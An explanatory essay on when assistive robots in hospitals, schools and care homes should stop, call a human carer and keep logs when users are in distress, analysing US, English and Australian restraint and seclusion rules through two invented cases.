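# Stop rules and human escalation for assistive robots when users are in distress

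## Assistive robots around people in distress

An assistive robot helps people through physical aid, social interaction, or both. Some stand on a table and tell stories, some roll along a corridor beside a patient, and a few support a person's full weight. Hospitals, schools, residential units and care homes use them with people who are ill, very young, disabled or old, and some of those people will become frightened, agitated or overwhelmed while the robot is with them. Someone has to decide in advance when the robot must stop in these situations, when it must call a human, and what it must record.

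Very little law or research directly addresses what an assistive robot should do when a user is in distress. Legislators wrote the rules on holding and confining people with human staff in mind, and researchers who put robots into wards and care homes have largely studied acceptance, mood and workload. Any answer therefore has to draw on neighbouring fields, whose lessons can fit robots poorly because a robot differs from a nurse in what it can notice and physically do.

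### The robots and where they work

Companion and therapy robots talk, sing, play games or respond to touch, but they seldom handle people. One of the better known is Robin, made by the Los Angeles company Expper Technologies, which Fortune (2025) described as a 1.2-metre machine with cartoonlike features on a screen and the voice of a seven-year-old girl. Euronews (2025) reported that Robin was in around 30 American health care facilities and was only about 30 per cent autonomous, with remote operators controlling it the rest of the time while clinical staff watched. The Los Angeles Times' *Expper Technologies Deploys 15 Therapeutic Robots Across Southern California Dental Clinics* gives the company's own figure of more than 40 robots in four states. When a child starts to cry in front of Robin, the first adult to notice may be a remote operator who has no responsibility for the child and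 cannot walk into the room.

Several hospitals use robots specifically to help children who are afraid. The Beatrix children's hospital in Groningen planned to start testing one in February 2026, according to OOG TV's *UMCG test sociale robot voor kinderen in februari* (2026). While staff insert a tube, the robot tells the child that they are a dolphin swimming through a cave and might feel something. A private clinic in Lima has a talking robot for children in long cancer treatment. If a child expresses fear or anxiety, it can reply with messages prepared by staff, as Diario Correo's *Auni* describes; the company has released no clinical studies of it. An experimental robot dog named Arty misbehaves on purpose so that autistic children can practise coping with frustration. *Could a Robot Dog-Caregiver Team Help Autistic…* (Ventsias, 2026) reports a pilot with one family. Robots like these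 could not do their job if they had to withdraw at the first sign of upset, so the stop rule has to depend partly on the robot's purpose.

Schools and therapists use social robots too. A robot called Buddy moves between the desks of an Israeli high school, including in classes for children with special needs, according to The Media Line's *Teaching-Support Robot Joins Classrooms at Israel Sci-Tech School in Kiryat Bialik*. HealthDay's *Robot-Assisted Therapy Beneficial for Children With Autism* (2026) summarises two randomised trials, one with 69 children in a clinic and one with 63 in a simpler set-up meant for schools and homes. In both, the children did as well with robot-assisted therapy as with standard treatment. These results don't show how a session should end when a child has had enough.

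The wider research on children and robots is more limited than the number of deployments suggests. Rudenko, Rudenko and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies in healthcare and education in *The Child Factor in Child–Robot Interaction* and found that nearly half of the studies they tabulated consisted of a single session of 25 minutes or less. Many of the healthcare studies had few participants and no control group. In many experiments a hidden person operated the robot, so some findings about children's reactions to robots partly reflect their reactions to the operator's timing and tact.

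Companion robots for adults range from the knee-high Lovot, which makes baby-like noises and is part of a study of about 70 people in four Singapore care centres, to talking machines that lead quizzes. In The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore*, the centres' operator said the robots are not there to replace staff in supervision or decisions. *Healthcare professionals' experiences with the SARA robot in long-term care* (Zuurbier and Smaling, 2025) is one of the few accounts of what such a robot does around upset residents. It reports interviews with seven Dutch professionals who used SARA, which plays music, videos and games, with people who have dementia or intellectual disabilities. The interviews describe particular incidents, good and bad, but seven interviews in two organisations that had already adopted the robot cannot show how often it helps.

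A second group of robots moves about to monitor, fetch or guide. Alter-Ego, a 1.2-metre robot in an Italian hospital, can bring a patient a bottle of water, lead them to treatment or stand in for a doctor working remotely, according to Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026). A university laboratory in New Hampshire runs a wheeled robot called Stretch in the home of a man with dementia, where it reminds him to eat, drink and exercise. Barcelona has distributed 600 small social robots to private homes and care centres in a pilot that extends its telecare service. Staff can switch on the robot's camera remotely in an emergency, but automatic alerts after a fall are still only hoped for, according to TechRider.ro's *Roboți dansatori oferă companie vârstnicilor din Barcelona*, which relays a Reuters report.

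The third group handles the body and includes table-top arms that carry a spoon to the mouth, bathing aids, and transfer robots that help move a person from bed to wheelchair. Japan has gone furthest with these robots. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, analysed 2017 survey answers from 857 Japanese nursing homes and found that 26 per cent had some kind of robot. The most common were monitoring devices that detect whether someone has left the bed or fallen (14.9 per cent). Only 7.7 per cent had transfer aids, and more than half of those homes had the kind that the care worker wears, like a powered brace. Just 3.3 per cent of all the homes had a transfer robot that the worker does not wear.

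Those figures are old, and use has certainly grown since. Nagasaki Prefecture's *令和6年度介護テクノロジー導入実態調査結果【概要】* (2025), a survey of local care providers, found that 75.3 per cent of respondents used care technology in 2024, up from 41.3 per cent in 2021. But that count includes information technology as well as robots, and only about a third of the providers replied. Outside Japan, Eggleston and colleagues call the use of care robots exploratory and sporadic. So it is still rare almost everywhere for a robot to lift a frightened adult, although robots that talk to crying children are already ordinary in some hospitals.

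### What distress looks like

Distress here means fear, pain, agitation or overwhelm that shows in speech, sound, movement or withdrawal, whether or not the person can name it. Its signs vary a good deal between groups and between individuals.

A three-year-old who is afraid of a needle will usually cry, stiffen, kick or hide their face against a parent. Nurses often use the FLACC scale to judge pain in children too young to describe it. The scale gives zero to two points each for the face, legs, activity, crying and how easily the child can be consoled. Some frightened children, however, go very quiet. In Groningen, a child who lies still while the tube goes in may be absorbed in the dolphin story or may have frozen, and an onlooker could easily mistake one for the other.

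An autistic child who does not speak may understand a great deal, and may communicate well with signs, pictures or a tablet as long as the tablet is within reach. When overwhelmed by their surroundings, the child may cover their ears, drop to the floor, bite their own hand, run, or shut down and stop responding. Rocking and hand-flapping are harder to interpret because many autistic people do both when they are happy or to keep themselves calm, so the sign to look for is a change from that child's usual pattern. A parent or key worker knows that pattern, but a robot introduced last week has little data to compare with. The robot's motors, bright screen and sudden voice may also be causing the distress. Rudenko and colleagues point out that developers made most social robots on the market for children in typical education, whose perception and emotional reactions may be quite different.

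An adult with dementia who is in distress may call out, pace, repeat the same question, grip the bed rail or clamp their mouth shut. They may be in pain and unable to say where, or may have forgotten, a minute after a careful explanation, why a machine is touching them. Dutch staff told Zuurbier and Smaling about a former farmer, restless all afternoon, who slowly calmed down while watching videos of cows and horses on the robot SARA. They also described residents whom the robot made worse, mostly because it added noise and movement when they were already overwhelmed. SARA was less effective at calming people who walked about when agitated, because it stays where staff put it.

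People in all these groups often express refusal through behaviour, which some robots are poorly equipped to recognise. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026) describes how the New Hampshire robot offers its user an exercise session and then asks him to "answer yes or no". He can do that, but someone who has lost speech will turn away, push the machine, or go rigid, and a program that listens only for the word "no" will not detect these refusals.

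A refusal can be hard to interpret even when the person can talk. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed residents, relatives and staff about a planned robot that would fetch nursing-home residents for therapy. Everyone agreed that the resident should make the final decision, but a therapist said that staff normally try at least twice to persuade a reluctant resident, reading the person's mood as they do, and doubted that a robot could pick up the nuances. Compliance can also mislead. One resident with an intellectual disability in the Dutch interviews became stressed because they felt obliged to engage with SARA, and may well have looked cooperative. A shove may be the only way a person who cannot use words can make a decision known. That is a good reason to treat it as a possible refusal until someone who knows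 the person has checked, even though not every shove is a considered decision.

### Stopping, calling and recording

A stop rule specifies in advance which signs make the robot end or suspend what it is doing. For instance, a care home might decide that the robot must stop all movement if a person cries out during a lift or pushes against its arm twice. Engineers distinguish protective stops from emergency stops. In a protective stop, the robot's safety system brings it to a controlled halt, from which it can resume. In an emergency stop, a person halts the robot by hand, usually with a red button, and it needs a deliberate reset before it can move again.

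Either kind of stop should leave the robot in a safe state, the one that puts the person in the least danger. Stopping all movement at once can be unsafe. A two-legged robot that loses power may fall onto a frail person beside it, and a patient lift that freezes at its highest point leaves the person hanging.

Escalation means that the robot passes an event to a named human, with a time limit for answering and a fallback if nobody does. The human is normally the carer, whoever is responsible for the person at that moment, such as a nurse, care worker, teacher or parent. A light flashing at an empty nurses' station is not escalation because it has no named recipient and no fallback.

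An event log is a time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, decided and did, and of how the humans responded.

A stop rule, human escalation and an incident log can each work as designed and still fail a person in distress if the robot has only one of them. A robot with only a stop rule halts at the first scream, but the terrified resident may then be left without help while the only care worker on the floor is busy elsewhere. With only escalation, the care worker is alerted at once, but the robot continues the movement that hurts until the worker arrives. With only a log, the manager can read about the incident the next morning, but the robot neither stops nor calls for help. If the robot stops and escalates but keeps no log, the harm takes longer to appear. The care worker comes and the resident settles, but a day later nobody can establish whether the robot stopped before or after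 the cry. A resident who has dementia or does not speak may be unable to correct the staff's or manufacturer's account, and the same thing may happen again on the next shift.

### Two cases

Two invented cases make the difficulty concrete.

In the first case, a nine-year-old living in a psychiatric residential unit begins to cry in the common room one evening and heads for the door. A wheeled social robot with a screen and a voice is standing near the door. The only staff member on duty is in the next room with another child. The robot's sensors detect the crying and the direction of movement, but not whether the child wants the toilet, a quieter room or the road outside. Even stopping can affect the child, because the robot may be in the way.

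In the second, a transfer robot is moving a care-home resident with dementia from bed to wheelchair, with one care worker alongside. Halfway across, the resident cries out. The resident may have a painful hip or be frightened at being off the ground, or may make this sound most mornings. The robot can stop where it is, return the resident to the bed, or finish the transfer to the chair. Each option ends the lift in a different place and takes a different number of seconds, and the care worker has very little time to choose.

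There are three broad answers to what a robot should do when a person is in distress. The first is to stop and hand over, which means breaking off its task, going to a safe state and passing the person to a carer. The second is to stay and soothe, which means remaining with the person and attempting de-escalation (calming without force) by voice, distraction, space or a changed environment. The third is to physically protect, which means using its body or grip to keep the person from harm, for example by staying in front of the door or by holding a struggling resident until their weight is safely on the chair. Physical protection may amount in law to restraint (immobilising a person or limiting their movement) or seclusion (keeping a person alone in a place they are prevented from leaving).

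## What the law on restraint and seclusion requires

A robot that stays in front of a door, or keeps hold of someone who is struggling, may be doing something the law allows only in an emergency, on a clinician's order and with trained people in the room. The rules vary by country and setting. American law treats psychiatric residential units, hospitals and nursing homes separately. England has one set of rules for schools and another for adults who cannot make a decision for themselves, and Australia has a scheme for aged care.

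None of the rules discussed here, which are the American regulation for residential units, the English schools guidance, and the federal guidance on restraint in nursing homes, mentions robots. Applying them to a machine therefore requires interpretation, and an inspector or a court might read them differently.

### Residential units for young people in the United States

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of Participation for the Use of Restraint or Seclusion* (2001) protects children in psychiatric residential units, like the nine-year-old in the first case. It applies to facilities other than hospitals that provide inpatient psychiatric care to people under 21. To receive payment from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, a facility must attest in writing that it complies.

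The regulation distinguishes restraint by hand from restraint by equipment. Personal restraint means physical force, "without the use of any device", that restrains the free movement of a resident's body. Two ordinary kinds of contact fall outside it: briefly holding a resident without undue force to calm or comfort them, and holding a resident's hand to escort them safely somewhere. Mechanical restraint means any device "attached or adjacent to the resident's body" that the resident cannot easily remove and that restricts their freedom of movement or normal access to their own body. (Some uses of drugs also count as restraint.)

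Seclusion means confining a resident alone, against their will, in a room or area they are physically prevented from leaving. In time out, a milder measure, staff send the resident to a particular area to regain self-control. Staff must monitor the resident there but may never physically stop them from leaving.

Staff may restrain or seclude a resident only in an "emergency safety situation", in which the resident's behaviour is unanticipated and puts someone at serious threat of violence or injury if nobody intervenes. They may never do so to coerce, discipline or retaliate, or for their own convenience. They may not restrain and seclude a resident at the same time, and either measure must suit the resident's age, size, condition and history, including any history of abuse.

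A physician or another licensed practitioner must order the intervention and choose the least restrictive one that is likely to work. A nurse may take a verbal order while colleagues are starting the intervention or immediately after the emergency ends, so staff can begin before there is a written order. Nobody may write a standing order or an "as needed" order. An order may last at most four hours for residents aged 18 to 21, two hours for those aged 9 to 17, and one hour for younger children. Staff must release the resident as soon as the emergency is over, even if the order has time left.

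The regulation also requires a physician or another suitably trained and licensed practitioner to assess the resident face to face within an hour of the start. The assessment covers the resident's physical and psychological state and whether the intervention was appropriate. Trained clinical staff must be physically present throughout a restraint. During seclusion they must be in the room or immediately outside it, continually assessing the resident, and video monitoring does not meet this requirement. Staff must demonstrate competence in de-escalation and the safe use of restraint before they take part, and again twice a year. After an intervention, the facility must record it, tell the parents if the resident is a minor, and hold debriefings.

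### American hospitals and nursing homes

Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, follow a different regulation, 42 CFR 482.13(e). Staff may restrain or seclude a patient only to ensure the immediate physical safety of the patient, staff or others, and must stop at the earliest possible time. Restraint means any manual method, device, material or equipment that immobilises a patient or reduces their ability to move their arms, legs, body or head freely. This definition is broader than the one for residential units because a device need not be attached to or near the patient's body. It excludes orthopaedic devices, protective helmets and physically holding a patient for a routine examination or test. A robot that steadied a child's arm for a routine test might therefore fall outside the definition, although the exclusion doesn't address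 a child who is fighting to get away.

The four-, two- and one-hour limits also apply in hospitals, but only to orders for violent or self-destructive behaviour, which clinicians may renew for up to 24 hours in total. A physician, another licensed practitioner or a specially trained nurse must see the patient in person within an hour. Unlike residential units, hospitals may restrain and seclude a patient at the same time, as long as trained staff watch continually, either face to face or through video and audio from close by. A remote operator in another city would not meet the requirements of either regulation.

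Nursing homes work mainly from a medical test. Inspectors for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees nursing homes, follow the guidance in CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025). CMS replaced that document in July 2025 to make technical changes but did not change the restraint section. The guidance shows how inspectors will read the law, though it isn't law itself.

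The State Operations Manual defines a physical restraint as any manual method, device, equipment or material that is attached or adjacent to the resident's body, that the resident cannot remove easily, and that restricts freedom of movement or normal access to the body. Unlike the regulation for residential units, the manual also explains "remove easily" and "freedom of movement". A resident can remove something easily if they can remove it intentionally, in the same way staff applied it. Freedom of movement means any change in place or position of all or part of the body that the person is physically able to control.

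A nursing home may use a restraint only to treat a medical symptom, and a tendency to fall generally does not qualify. The home needs a practitioner's order and evidence that gentler measures failed. It must use the least restrictive restraint for the least time and keep reassessing whether the resident still needs it. If a resident becomes violent and someone is in imminent danger, staff may restrain the resident before getting an order, but they must get one during the restraint or immediately after applying it, monitor the resident directly, and stop when the danger ends. A family cannot authorise a restraint that the resident doesn't medically need, even by signing a consent form when the robot arrives.

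Inspectors consider a device's effect on the resident as well as what staff intended. In one CMS example, staff put a man who could walk in a beanbag chair every afternoon while they looked after other people. He could not get up from it and told the inspector he felt humiliated. The staff had not recognised the chair as a restraint, but CMS still treats it as a restraint for convenience and holds the facility responsible for knowing the effects of its devices. The manual's other examples include a chair so close to a wall that the resident cannot rise, a tightly tucked sheet, and a bed rail that one resident can lower and another cannot.

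### Alarms that keep people still

Position-change alarms are the closest thing in this guidance to a monitoring robot. They use pressure pads in beds and chairs, clips on clothing or infrared beams to alert staff when a resident moves. CMS accepts that homes may use them, but warns that an audible alarm may act as a restraint on some residents, who avoid getting up because the noise embarrasses them and annoys others. CMS lists other possible effects, including incontinence, disturbed sleep, and fear or agitation in residents who mistake the sound for a warning of danger. It also says there is no evidence that these alarms prevent or reduce falls. Door and lift alarms for people who wander are a separate category.

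A robot that says "please sit down" whenever a resident stands could have the same effect, perhaps a stronger one, because it is in the room and appears to be watching. If it sent a silent message to the care worker's phone instead, the resident would have no alarm to fear setting off, though they might still fear the robot itself. In a nursing home, the way a robot calls for help can therefore affect whether it is restraining someone. A loud call in the bedroom may be useful if a resident has collapsed, but making one every time a resident moves risks causing the problem CMS describes.

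### English schools

Since April 2026, schools in England have had new guidance, the Department for Education's *Restrictive interventions, including use of reasonable force, in schools* (2026). Most of it is advice that schools should follow unless they have good reason not to, but the part on recording uses of force is statutory.

It defines restraint as an intervention, other than a punishment, that immobilises a pupil or limits their movement, with or without direct contact. Examples include holding a pupil's arms to their sides and taking away a pupil's crutches. Seclusion means confining a pupil away from others and preventing them from leaving. Staff can do this by blocking the way out or by making the pupil believe they will be punished for trying to leave. Under the American rule for residential units, creating that belief would not be enough, because something must physically prevent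 the resident from leaving.

All school staff have a legal power to use reasonable force to stop a pupil from injuring themselves or others, committing an offence, damaging property or causing disorder. Before using force, they should judge whether it is necessary, considering whether something less restrictive would work and whether stepping in would do more harm than the behaviour itself. They should also judge whether it is proportionate, which means using the least force for the least time and allowing for the pupil's size, medical conditions and special educational needs. If the intervention is escalating the situation, staff should try something else. They should also try to understand how the pupil is feeling and use that to decide whether to continue. According to the guidance, pupils who don't speak may express pain, fear or confusion through their actions, which can lead staff to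 restrain them disproportionately often.

The department's grounds for seclusion are narrower than those for force: it advises schools to seclude a pupil only to protect other people from harm while the pupil is highly dysregulated. Someone should supervise the pupil at all times and let them leave as soon as the immediate risk has fallen. Comforting a distressed pupil or taking a child's hand on the way to assembly does not count as using force, and the department tells schools not to adopt "no contact" policies because they can leave staff unable to protect a child.

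### Adults who lack capacity in England and Wales

Section 6 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is the main provision on restraining a person aged 16 or over who lacks the capacity to make a particular decision. Section 5 protects carers from liability for acts of care that they reasonably believe to be in such a person's best interests. If a carer intends to restrain the person, section 6 allows that protection only if the carer reasonably believes that the act is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the act is proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is.

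Restraint under section 6 includes using or threatening force to do something the person resists, and restricting their liberty of movement whether or not they resist. A resident with dementia who sits quietly because a machine is blocking their path may therefore be under restraint. The restraint must be meant to prevent harm to that person, whereas the schools guidance reserves seclusion for protecting others. If the restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty, the care home needs authority beyond section 6.

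### Aged care in Australia

Australia's Aged Care Act 2024, which took effect on 1 November 2025, starts with the broadest definition. It defines a restrictive practice as any practice or intervention that has the effect of restricting a person's rights or freedom of movement. The rules made under the Act cover chemical, environmental, mechanical and physical restraint, and seclusion. Environmental restraint, the category least familiar from the American rules, covers limits on a person's free access to their surroundings, including objects and activities. A robot that kept a resident out of the garden could therefore be a form of environmental restraint even if it never touched them.

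The individual categories are narrower than the general definition because they depend on purpose. A device counts as mechanical restraint when the provider uses it mainly to influence the person's behaviour, but not when the provider uses it for therapy. A person can be secluded even in a room with an open door, if those in charge imply that the person may not leave or do nothing to make leaving possible.

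In Australia, providers may use a restrictive practice only as a last resort to prevent harm to the person or others. They must try alternatives first, choose the least restrictive form for the shortest time, and monitor the person throughout. They also need informed consent from the person or a substitute decision-maker, but consent alone does not make an unnecessary restraint lawful. The law relaxes some of these requirements during an emergency.

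### Why a robot is not a pair of hands

A nurse in an American residential unit who takes a crying eight-year-old by the hand and walks her to a quieter room is not restraining her, because the definition of personal restraint excludes holding a resident's hand to escort them. That exception doesn't cover a robot that leads the child by the hand with a soft gripper, because it applies only to personal restraint, which by definition involves no device. The same is true of a robot that puts its arms around a child to comfort her.

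Even so, a robot's grip counts as a restraint only if it meets the definition of mechanical restraint, which depends on whether the child can easily get free. A gripper that opens at a light pull probably falls outside the definition, while one that needs a spoken command probably falls within it, at least for a child who is too upset to speak. A regulator could extend the comforting exception to machines, since its drafters were most likely distinguishing being held by a person from being held by a device such as a strap, and had no view about robots that hug. Until a regulator does so, a facility that relies on the exception is taking a legal risk.

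The word "adjacent" is harder to apply because the residential-unit regulation doesn't set a distance. A robot parked across a room from a child is hardly adjacent to the child's body, but it becomes adjacent when the child reaches it and cannot get past. The nursing-home example of the chair by the wall supports this reading, because the chair is also an ordinary object that restrains someone only by its position. That example comes from guidance for a different kind of facility, so it is persuasive but not binding.

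This reading could, however, cover too much. A laundry trolley left in a corridor is also a device, and a small child may be unable to move it, but nobody would expect a physician to write an order for it. An inspector could reasonably limit mechanical restraint to equipment that somebody uses on a resident. The case for calling a robot a restraint is still stronger than for a trolley, because someone chose how the robot would behave when a child approached. If the manufacturer programmed it to hold its position in front of a child who is trying to leave, the obstruction is deliberate. The argument that it restrained anyone is weaker if its battery ran out in the doorway, though in a nursing home CMS's treatment of unintentional restraint would still count against the facility.

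Whether a robot is a restraint depends as much on its weight and brakes as on its software. A nine-year-old can push a light robot on free wheels out of the way but may be unable to move a heavy one that locks its wheels when it stops. The same model could be a restraint for one child and not for another, just as a bed rail can be a restraint for some residents and not others.

Blocking by a robot is also hard to classify under rules that list blocking by name. Washington State's social services department (DSHS) counts blocking techniques as a physical intervention, but it defines physical interventions as manual techniques, wording that describes a care worker's use of their arm or body. A robot that blocked someone in the same way could arguably fall outside the policy.

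### Stopping can restrict movement too

The English example of the crutches shows why a robot that stops may still restrain someone. If a motorised walking frame locks its wheels when it detects that the pupil leaning on it is upset, the pupil can no longer walk, just as if a teacher had taken the crutches away. Whether a pre-set lock counts as an "intervention" is debatable, but a school would do better to avoid the dispute. A robot that rolls away to give a distressed pupil space would raise the same problem if the pupil's walking aid were still on its tray.

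For a transfer robot, the first step is to establish what the resident could do without it. The *Physical Restraint Pathway*, a checklist for nursing homes, begins with whether the resident can move their body without the device. If they cannot, the device is not a restraint. The federal manual protects movement of any body part the person can control, so a sling that pins the arms of a resident who cannot stand or walk may still restrict movement they had before.

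If the resident in the second case begins to struggle halfway through the transfer, the manual's examples help determine what the robot may do. Holding a resident down while providing care that they are resisting meets the definition of physical restraint. CMS also lists holding a confused resident's arms and legs down to finish the care as a restraint for convenience. It distinguishes this from briefly holding someone solely to give immediate and necessary medical care that a practitioner has ordered, which does not include a routine move to a wheelchair.

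This cannot sensibly mean that the robot must let go of her in mid-air. Supporting her weight until she is safely down, by the shorter of the two routes, is different from tightening the hold to continue the transfer. The guidance does not make that distinction for lifts, so a care home would have to make it in its own procedures before using the robot.

Robots that carry people raise a related problem. In one of the manual's examples of involuntary seclusion, a nurse aide was annoyed by the insults of a man who could not move his wheelchair without staff. She wheeled him into an unused shower room and stood outside until he was quiet. A self-driving wheelchair that stops in an empty corridor when it detects shouting would put its user in much the same position, though without malice and with no staff member nearby.

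### Powers that belong to staff

The permissions in these rules belong to people. In English schools, members of staff may use reasonable force. In American residential units, "staff" means individuals the facility employs full-time, part-time or on contract, and only a physician or another licensed practitioner can order a restraint. Permission under section 6 of the Mental Capacity Act depends on what the carer reasonably believes, and a robot has no beliefs that a court could examine.

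The law therefore has a gap when a machine acts alone. Lawyers could argue that a robot that blocks or grips somebody without human instruction restrains them without authority, because nobody with the power to authorise the restraint has done so. They could also argue that only a person can restrain someone, so the robot's action is an equipment fault, like a jammed door. The second view would leave the resident worse protected, because the time limits, the one-hour assessment and the duty to stay with them apply only when somebody has imposed restraint or seclusion. The duty on English schools to record significant uses of force has a similar weakness because it concerns force by a member of staff, although a separate duty to record restraint and seclusion may cover some of the same events.

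The first view seems better for any robot that its maker or owner designed to hold or block people. The facility put it there and chose its settings, and people need the same protection whether a person or a robot restrains them. Rules based on effects support this view more readily than rules based on staff actions. American nursing homes are responsible for the effects of their devices, and Australian aged-care providers for practices that have the effect of restricting movement. The Mental Capacity Act supports it less, because section 6 concerns acts that a carer intends as restraint. If no carer intended the robot's action as restraint, a court would have to consider the decision to deploy the robot or other areas of law, such as negligence.

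To close the gap, a facility might have a physician approve a setting that makes the robot stand in the doorway whenever a particular child runs towards it. In an American residential unit, that looks very much like a standing order, which the regulation prohibits. Under the ban, somebody has to judge the actual emergency, and a response programmed in advance bypasses that judgement. A stop rule that only makes the robot halt, withdraw and call someone, without trapping anybody, can be set in advance without a restraint order.

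A remote operator doesn't solve the problem either. An operator with the right training and a contract with the facility might qualify as staff, but could not be physically present during a restraint. During seclusion, the operator would be watching the child by video, which the regulation specifically rules out as a substitute for physical presence.

### The nine-year-old at the door

We assume that the unit in the first case is an American residential facility, and that the robot moves into the doorway ahead of the crying child and stays there while the only staff member is next door.

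The robot has detected a child crying and walking towards a door. This is not an emergency safety situation, because neither behaviour poses a serious threat of violence or injury. If the unit's staff know that this child has run into the road before, the danger is more real, but the behaviour is also no longer wholly unanticipated, and they should have planned for it by some means other than a robot in the doorway.

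If the child is the only person in the room and there is no other way out, the robot has probably secluded them. The regulation doesn't define "alone", but it requires trained clinical staff to stay close and keep assessing the child, which would make little sense if a talking robot counted as company. If the child then pushes against the robot and can't move it, the robot has arguably become a mechanical restraint too. Using restraint and seclusion together would breach the regulation even in an emergency.

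Nobody has ordered any of this, and the staff member next door is not watching the child and cannot do so from there. The facility would be in breach within seconds, long before the two-hour limit for a nine-year-old mattered.

It is safer for the robot to clear the doorway first and then call the staff member, because a robot that freezes at the first sign of distress might still obstruct the child by stopping in the doorway. If moving away risks hitting the child, the robot has no good option, which is a reason for the unit to keep it from parking near exits at all. CMS gives nursing-home staff an example of another approach. A resident with dementia wants to leave the building to meet her children at the school bus, and the staff member walks with her and talks about the children without disputing her plan. A robot could perhaps keep a child company in a similar way, if it always stayed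 beside or behind them.

The legal position changes once the staff member arrives. She can hold the child briefly to comfort them, which isn't restraint. If the child is about to run into traffic, she can begin a restraint, obtain the order, stay throughout and have a practitioner assess the child within the hour. She might even use the robot to block the doorway for a moment. The robot would be in the same place as before, but a trained person would have judged that there was an emergency and would be there to end the intervention.

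In an English residential school, the staff member could use reasonable force to stop the child from running into the road. She would have less support for shutting the child in alone, since the guidance reserves seclusion for protecting other people and the danger here is to the child. The robot has no power to do either. If it told the child that leaving meant punishment, and the child believed it and stayed in the room alone, that could meet the English definition of seclusion even if the robot didn't block the door.

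## The case for stopping and handing over to a person

Stopping has a legal advantage over the other two answers because a robot that halts, clears the way and calls a carer needs no restraint order. There are also moral and practical arguments for it. Someone in distress may be refusing what the robot is doing. The robot usually cannot find out why they are upset, and pausing needlessly tends to do less harm than carrying on wrongly. If these arguments hold, stopping should be the default, and a designer who wants a robot to do something else should have to justify it for that robot, task and user.

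### Distress as a possible refusal

Consent to a robot's help can end at any moment. A resident who agreed to a transfer may change their mind two minutes later. Many of the people these robots help never consented in the ordinary sense, because a parent, another relative or a care home decided for them. They can still object, even if only through their behaviour.

In the United States, federally funded researchers who study children generally need the parents' permission and, if the child is capable of giving it, the child's assent. The regulations define assent as affirmative agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. With babies and toddlers, researchers commonly use what amounts to a stop rule. They decide beforehand what will count as dissent, such as sustained crying or turning away, and end the session when they see it.

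The law of England and Wales has a similar rule for research on people aged 16 or over who lack the capacity to consent. Under section 33 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, researchers may not do anything to which the person appears to object, "whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise", unless they are trying to protect the person from harm or reduce pain or discomfort. If the person indicates in any way that they want to leave the project, researchers must withdraw them without delay. But researchers may continue a treatment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that ending it would put the person's health at significant risk.

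Section 33 doesn't apply to ordinary care, but it would make a good model for a robot's stop rule. It treats behaviour as an objection without requiring words or proof that the person thought it over, and it makes an exception where stopping would be dangerous. It is also odd to apply such rules only to research, since a robot can frighten a child just as much in ordinary care. A university that tests a storytelling robot on a children's ward would normally have to end the session when a child dissents. If the hospital bought the same robot a year later, those research rules would no longer apply.

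The comparison has limits because people can decline research but often can't go without care. A resident has to get out of bed at some point, and a sick child may need the tube. Even in American research, an ethics board can let a study proceed without a child's assent if the study offers an important health benefit that the child cannot get elsewhere. The argument from dissent is therefore strongest for a robot that offers a game or a song. It is weaker for a transfer, though staff can often postpone one for half an hour, and weakest for urgent treatment.

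Even necessary care may not have to be done by a robot. A resident who screams as a mechanical arm approaches may be willing to let a care worker do the same job. Continuing with the robot won't show whether the resident is refusing the care or the machine, but a carer can take over and find out by offering to do it by hand.

Staff may disagree about what to do even when a person explicitly refuses. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study in which a robot films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls, and the person asks it to stop. Medical staff wanted to respect the request immediately, while caregivers thought they needed the observation to do their job. In another study they review, older people and carers agreed that autonomy should come before other values, except where safety was at risk. If professionals can disagree about a plain request, a robot should pause and leave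 the decision to someone who can be held responsible for it, rather than settle the matter by continuing.

### What a needless pause costs

When the resident in the second case cries out, they may be in pain and need a nurse, or afraid and need reassurance, or making a habitual sound that may need no response. The robot cannot reliably tell these apart, so it needs a response that is tolerable whichever is true.

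How confident the robot must be that carrying on is safe depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that carrying on would harm the person, *H* how bad that harm would be, and *C* how bad a needless pause would be. Pausing is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If carrying on wrongly is 20 times as bad as pausing needlessly, the robot should pause whenever *p* exceeds 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

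The case for a default stop therefore depends heavily on needless pauses doing little harm. Pausing a storytelling robot usually does little, though a child whom the story was calming loses that comfort. Repeated pauses can do more harm. If a transfer robot halts every morning because a resident habitually calls out, the resident spends longer half-dressed and the care worker may learn to ignore the alert.

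Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* for MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that holds patients with weak upper bodies during a breast X-ray. Radiographers cannot hold the patient themselves because of the radiation. For each step of the planned procedure, the team asked what would follow if it failed to happen, happened when it should not, came too early or late, or used a wrong value.

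In one step, the patient or radiographer requests a protective stop. Stefanakos and colleagues rated the hazard as high if the robot missed the request, responded late, or stopped only some of its motors, meaning that the failure could credibly harm the patient. They rated an unrequested stop as a low hazard because it would mainly interrupt the work and perhaps worry the patient.

These ratings are expert judgements about a procedure the team had modelled but not yet tried with patients. The team had tested the arms on a 50-kilogram mannequin and demonstrated them on a colleague. They acknowledge that their scale has only one level for non-physical harm, "annoyance", and that small irritations can build up into serious distress. For a patient who has struggled into position and must now start again, a needless stop could be more harmful than its "low" rating suggests. Still, it would almost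 certainly be less harmful than arms that keep moving after she has asked them to stop.

### Where distress is foreseeable

A stricter position is that nobody should use a robot where distress is foreseeable. A stop rule protects people only after they have become upset. If a resident screams during most robot transfers, the care home is waiting until she is frightened each time before deciding not to use the robot. A carer then has to take over anyway, so the home could have spared her the experience by assigning the carer from the start.

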